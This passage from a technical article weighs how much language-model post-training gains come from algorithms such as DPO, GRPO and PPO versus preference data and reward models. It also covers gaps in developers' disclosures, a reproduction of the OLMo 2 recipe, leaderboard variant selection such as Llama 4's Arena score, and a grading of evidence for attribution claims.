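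The result for ORPO depends on which DPO runs it is compared with. DPO's standard deviation is 2.3 in the 20-method comparison but about 0.7 in the three corrected runs. Against those three runs, ORPO's 4.8-point lead would pass even the strict threshold, with a p-value of about 0.001.

Li suspects that the fault affects other studies. Readers can rule it out when repeated runs give different scores, as Tülu 3's did. When the error bar is zero or close to it, they need to check that the training losses differ, which they can't do in the many reports that give only a standard deviation.

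### Does the ordering hold?

The 1-point estimate for the loss function is the least reliable. It matches the original spread among DPO, IPO and KTO, which was 0.7 points at 0.5B and 1.2 at 1.5B. But the spread is 3.2 points in the corrected 1.5B runs, and the four preference losses differ by 5.6 points at 7B. Loss functions made a much larger difference within online reinforcement learning. GSPO, a version of GRPO that works with whole responses instead of tokens, scored 39.6 at 1.5B, about 18 points below SGRPO, although GSPO's score came from an earlier checkpoint.

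The 9-point figure for online training is SGRPO's lead over DPO at 1.5B. At that size SGRPO led SFT by only 3.6 points, and at 0.5B it was slightly behind both. SGRPO also used about eight times as much GPU time as DPO at 1.5B, so its lead over DPO can't be credited to the algorithm alone.

The 50 points for scale come from comparing models that differ 14-fold in size, so a narrower range would have given a smaller number. The scoring rule also affects the result. From 3B to 7B, the untrained chat models gain 65 points in Li's test, while Alibaba reports a gain of only 6 points for the corresponding base models.

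The ordering also leaves out reward models and preference data, two of the ingredients that developers credit most often. Li didn't compare versions of different quality, so the study can't show whether either matters more than the algorithm.

### Keeping DPO and changing the data

Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) instead varied the data in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, training models on five public preference datasets with the same DPO settings. They first checked the datasets' labels with a reward model, FsfairX. In four of the datasets, it scored the chosen response higher in only 70–80% of pairs. The labels and scores disagreed less often in the fifth, which consists of correct and deliberately broken code.

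A disagreement doesn't prove that the label is wrong, since reward models also make mistakes. The check also wasn't entirely independent, because FsfairX had trained on UltraFeedback, one of the five datasets. A better test is to train without the disputed pairs. Doing so improved the results for all five datasets and both main models, by 0.5 to 1.5 points. Djuhera and colleagues report no repeated seeds, so the smallest gains could be due to chance, but chance is unlikely to explain improvements in all ten comparisons.

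They then built a new dataset, UltraMix, by filtering all five for good prompts and labels that agreed with the reward model. When the first version did poorly on coding and instruction following, they added examples for those and other skills. The final version has 190,000 pairs, 81% of them from Tülu 3's preference data, and is 30% smaller than that dataset. The table gives averages over 14 benchmarks. Both models had first gone through SFT on Tülu 3's data.

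| Preference data | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.1 | 56.6 |
| HelpSteer2 | 50.4 | 57.0 |
| UltraFeedback | 51.4 | 58.4 |
| Tülu 3's | 54.0 | 59.6 |
| Tülu 3's, without disputed pairs | 54.9 | 60.5 |
| UltraMix, without the reward filter | 52.9 | 58.8 |
| UltraMix | 56.0 | 62.1 |

UltraMix beat Tülu 3's data by 2.1 and 2.5 points on these two models, and by 1.1 to 1.9 points on six others. Some of this gain may not carry over to other tests, because Djuhera and colleagues revised the mixture after seeing its results on the same benchmarks. But the training algorithm was the same throughout, so it can't explain the improvement.

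The reward model can explain part of the gain. Without the reward filter, both models scored more than 3 points lower, and the mixture did worse than Tülu 3's original data. But the filter alone wasn't enough. When it was applied to all five datasets without the other steps, the Llama model scored only 51.7. Readers of a report that listed only the training stages would credit this gain entirely to better data.

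When only the preference data changed, the Qwen model's GSM8K score ranged from 71.9 with HelpSteer2 to 82.7 with UltraMix. That 10.8-point range is nearly twice the range across Li's four preference losses at the same model size. The comparison is only suggestive because Li started from Alibaba's finished chat model and trained directly on GSM8K problems, while Djuhera and colleagues used general preference data.

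## What the reports leave out and how far their attributions can be trusted

Djuhera and colleagues could show what the reward filter added to UltraMix because they published scores with and without it. Few model reports contain enough figures for such a comparison. The tables list what developers disclosed about seven recipes. "Not found" marks items missing from the developer's main report.

| Model | Preference data | Its cost | Reward model |
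|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 33,207 ranked prompts | With compute, "a fraction" of GPT-3's cost | 6B, 72.4% accuracy |
| Llama 2 | 1,418,091 comparisons | Not found | Several sizes, 63.2% accuracy on helpfulness and 64.5% on safety |
| Nemotron-4 340B | About 10,000 rated pairs | Not found | 340B, 92.0 on RewardBench |
| Llama 3 | Shares by topic, but no total | Not found | Not found |
| Tülu 3 | Entire dataset | Not found | Used only to start the value model |
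| DeepSeek-R1 | 66,000 pairs and 106,000 safety prompts | Not found | Accuracy not found |
| Olmo 3 | Entire dataset | Not found | None in the preference stage |

| Model | Failed or abandoned attempts | Repeated seeds | Post-training compute | Matched ablations of the policy | Released training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | Unstable 175B reward models | Reward models only | SFT and PPO-ptx | Pretraining text in PPO | None |
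| Llama 2 | Abilities lost in V3 | Not found | Not found | Share of safety data | None |
| Nemotron-4 340B | Side effects of DPO | Not found | Not found | Not found | Human preference data |
| Llama 3 | Several, without scores | Not found | Not found | Share of safety data | None |
| Tülu 3 | Online DPO, rejection sampling | SFT only | Times for some stages | Many, mostly at 8B | All stages |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Small base models, step-by-step reward models | Not found | GPU hours | PPO settings, on a smaller model | None |
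| Olmo 3 | Imitating the chosen responses | Not found | Times for some stages | Several, at 7B | All stages |

The missing costs matter to anyone deciding what to buy, because outside estimates suggest that prices differ enormously. Interconnects estimates $8 million for Llama 2, or about $5.60 per human comparison. Geng and colleagues estimate $10,000 for GPT-4o's ratings in Tülu 3, or 3 to 5 cents per prompt. If those estimates are even roughly right, a small gain from model-written labels could be much better value than a larger one from human labels.

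Without compute figures, readers can't tell whether a later stage helped because of its method or because the model trained for longer. The Llama 2 paper (Touvron et al.) gives GPU hours only for pretraining, including 1,720,320 for the 70B model. It says PPO ran for 200 to 400 iterations at about 330 seconds each for the 70B model, or 18 to 37 hours, but doesn't give the number of GPUs. Even with 1,000 GPUs, PPO would have used about 2% as much GPU time as pretraining, but this estimate excludes rejection sampling, the reward models and every run that Meta discarded.

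Meta disclosed less about Llama 3's reward models than about Llama 2's, although Llama 3 used more kinds. For mathematics, Meta trained reward models to judge both final answers and individual steps, and used them to discard training examples with faulty reasoning. It did not report how accurate these models were or give a score for a version of Llama 3 trained without them.

### What closed developers publish

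OpenAI disclosed less about GPT-4 than about InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues listed InstructGPT's learning rates, batch sizes and prompt counts. A year later, OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gave no details of the model's size, hardware, training compute, dataset construction or training method, and cited competition and safety as the reasons. Outsiders can test GPT-4's answers, but they can't tell how much of its improvement came from the data, the reward model or the algorithm.

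*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores developers out of 100 on how much they disclose. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, perhaps partly because the index added new indicators and companies. Companies tended to report evaluations of their models' capabilities and risks, but they were weaker on methods, reproducibility and overlap between training and test data. The five scored members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading developers, scored in the middle. The index suggests that large firms want to avoid a very low rank but have little incentive to be highly transparent.

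Overlap between training and test data can make memorised answers look like the result of a better method. Touvron and colleagues searched Llama 2's pretraining data for benchmark questions. The 70B base model scored 68.9 on MMLU overall, 68.0 on questions with little overlap and 78.2 on questions that appeared mostly or entirely in the training data, so the overlap raised the overall score by about a point at most. The check covered the base model, so it doesn't rule out overlap introduced during post-training.

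Outsiders would struggle to make such a check themselves. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, repeated part of the training of the Allen Institute's OLMo 2 1B. They inserted one document, chosen at random, from each of 7,814 matched pairs, then tested whether the inserted documents could be identified. For documents that appeared once in training, methods that used only the retrained model did little better than chance. Comparing the retrained model with the institute's own version, which was trained without the inserted documents, still identified only 3.8% of them at a false-positive rate of 1%.

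Whole collections were much easier to identify. The test needed 13 matched pairs for an 80% chance of detecting that the model had trained on a collection when the institute's version was used for comparison, and 87 pairs when only an earlier checkpoint was available. An outsider could use this approach to check whether a model had trained on a benchmark, but would need similar documents that the developer hadn't used, the model's token probabilities and a suitable comparison model. Closed developers rarely provide all of these.

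### How a sincere attribution can mislead

Developers run most ablations on small models, because running them on large ones costs too much, and then apply the results to the large models. OpenAI found with its 1.3B model that weighting the added pretraining text at 20 or more restored the benchmark scores that PPO had lowered. It used a weight of 27.8 for its PPO-ptx models, but they still trailed GPT-3 on reading comprehension and translation.

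Model size can reverse an effect. On TruthfulQA, OpenAI's PPO models generally gave more answers that human graders judged true and informative than GPT-3 did, but the 1.3B PPO-ptx model did slightly worse than the 1.3B GPT-3. A developer who tested the recipe only at that size would have concluded that it made answers less truthful.

Unequal tuning can make a new method look better than an old one. For the 175B SFT model, OpenAI tried five learning rates and tuned the number of passes over the data. It tried only two learning rates each for the competing FLAN and T0 models. For the version of GPT-3 with an example prompt, two researchers each spent an hour looking for good prompts.

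Trying more settings raises a method's best score even if the method is no better on average. If scores vary between settings with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of five settings will be about 2.3 points above the average, and the best of two about 1.1. That 1.2-point difference is as large as PPO's biggest lead over DPO in average score on any of Ivison and colleagues' five datasets. FLAN and T0, however, lost about 70% of their comparisons with the SFT model, which is probably too many for tuning to be the main reason.

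Choosing a checkpoint by the scores that later appear in the report has a similar effect. OpenAI avoided this in its main human evaluation by choosing its SFT models on prompts from one group of customers and running the final comparison on prompts from another. That separation is harder with public benchmarks, because a team that watches its benchmark scores throughout development has already used those scores to make decisions.

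Publishing only successful experiments adds the same kind of luck to reported gains. If scores varied as much as they did between Tülu 3's 70B SFT seeds, the best of ten identical runs would beat their average by about 1.7 to 2.3 points. A developer who tried ten useless changes and published only the best could honestly report a gain of that size. Accounts of failed runs are useful even without scores, because they give readers some idea of how many changes were tried.

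### What a developer gains from its own explanation

A firm benefits when others adopt a method it invented, but it may lose an advantage by describing a method its competitors lack. If its advantage lies in its data, it has a reason to explain the algorithm at length and only outline the data. The space a report gives to an ingredient is therefore poor evidence of how much it matters. Meta, for example, credited much of Llama 3's quality to data but did not disclose the number of comparisons.

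Other organisations also have an interest in what they report. The Allen Institute's case for open models is stronger if public recipes can match private ones, and Kili Technology, which sells data labelling, stresses that human-guided data is still needed. Their claims may still be true, but a conclusion that suits the organisation that reached it needs more evidence.

Some organisations also published evidence against their own methods. Nvidia researchers found that the company's RPO method did no better than DPO on the same data. DeepSeek, which introduced GRPO, reported that PPO nearly caught up after a change to one setting. Meta dropped the margin term it had promoted for Llama 2. This evidence deserves extra weight because the organisations had some reason not to publish it.

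### Repeating the OLMo 2 recipe

The Allen Institute publishes more than almost any other developer, so OLMo 2 is a good test of how complete a public recipe can be. Banaei and colleagues ran the 1B model through the official SFT, DPO and two RLVR stages. The institute had released the data, code and commands, along with its logs for SFT and DPO.

DPO was the easiest stage to match. The settings agreed with the institute's log except for details such as file names and the starting model, and both runs took 2,905 steps. The institute's logged SFT run started from a checkpoint that isn't public and summed the loss over all tokens. Banaei and colleagues used the code's default, which averaged the loss within each small batch. This choice changes how much long responses count, so their SFT stage was not an exact repeat.

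The RLVR stages were harder to reconstruct because the institute's logged settings and exact code version were not public. The names of its experiments gave learning rates of $7 \times 10^{-7}$ and $9 \times 10^{-7}$, while its published commands set $5 \times 10^{-7}$. Banaei and colleagues followed the commands. The names may be left over from earlier attempts, but nobody outside the institute can tell without the logs. The difference could matter, since a similar increase, from $3 \times 10^{-7}$ to $5 \times 10^{-7}$, may be one reason Tülu 3.1 improved on Tülu 3.

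Even a public settings file may not match the settings used in training. One such file set the weight of a loss term to $10^{-5}$ for the last part of pretraining, but the version of the code that Banaei and colleagues used ignored this value and applied $10^{-4}$.

The released model also came from step 2,000 of the final RLVR stage, which lasted 2,604 steps in the repeat. As with Tülu 3.1's checkpoint, its scores may partly reflect luck in the choice of step.

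Banaei and colleagues were studying whether training leaves detectable traces of documents and didn't repeat the benchmark tests, so their work gives no reason to think that OLMo 2's published scores are wrong. But it does show that a reader with the data, code and commands may still be unable to repeat the exact run behind a score. Readers have none of the training data for most other developers' models, so they couldn't find such discrepancies there.

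### Llama 4 and the choice among private variants

Chatbot Arena ranks models by visitors' votes and hides the models' names so that voters can't favour a familiar brand. But *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that models can become too closely adapted to the formats and topics popular on the site.

When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it advertised a high Arena score for the Maverick model. As the announcement noted, the score came from an experimental version that Meta had optimised for conversation, not the version people could download. The downloadable version ranked below several older models when Arena tested it.

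The site's operators said Meta should have made the customisation clearer, and changed their rules. Meta replied that it experiments with many kinds of custom variants, and denied a separate accusation that it had trained on test sets. The two versions of Maverick had different post-training, so the gap between their ranks suggests that post-training can strongly affect a chat ranking. Meta didn't publish enough about the experimental version for outsiders to tell which change was responsible.

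*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) argues that the problem was wider. The site let a small group of developers test several models privately and publish only their preferred model's score. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most in the period studied. The site's Bradley–Terry scores assume that published results are an unbiased sample, and this practice breaks that assumption. In a simulation, testing ten variants raised the best score by about 100 points, equivalent to winning 64% of votes against an otherwise equal model. Submitting several variants also gave an advantage in experiments on the real site, even when the models were identical or nearly so.

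The operators disputed some of the paper's facts and its simulation, and said that any developer was free to submit more models for testing. Their objection has some merit, because the best of ten different models may really be better than the average one. If the variants' scores are normally distributed, a gain of 100 points requires a standard deviation of about 65 points, so the gain in the simulation probably reflects large differences between variants more than luck in the voting. If the models are identical, however, any gain from choosing the best score is luck.

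The number of variants a developer tests matters as much for attribution as the winning score. Suppose a developer tests ten post-training recipes on a leaderboard and credits its published rank to the new reward model in the winning recipe. Readers would need the other nine scores to judge that claim. If the developer then releases a different model, the published score isn't evidence about the model people use.

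### How much weight each kind of evidence deserves

| Weight | Evidence | What it supports | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | Every combination tested, with repeated runs | How the gain divides, for that model and those tests | PPO and DPO on five datasets comes closest, but without repeats of each combination |
| High | Ablation at the released model's size, with an effect well beyond the variation between seeds | That the ingredient helped, and roughly how much in that recipe | Removing mathematics data from Tülu 3 8B's SFT mix |
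| Moderate | Ablation on a smaller model, or a single run | The direction of a large effect | Changing the mathematics teacher in *MOPD* |
| Low | Stage table | The total gain, but not its division | Nemotron-4 340B's DPO and RPO stages |
| Very low | Comparison without published scores | What the developer chose after its own tests | Llama 3's choice of DPO over PPO |
| Almost none | Assertion, or a rank chosen from private variants | What the developer considers important or wants to advertise | Llama 4's Arena score |

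A result moves up a grade if an independent group repeats it or if it goes against the developer's interest. It moves down a grade if the new method was tuned more than the old one, if the developer used the same test to choose the checkpoint, if the test closely resembles the training data, or if the developer's own reward model scored the outputs. A very large effect can still be credible despite several of these problems, but a difference of a point or less usually isn't credible if there is even one.
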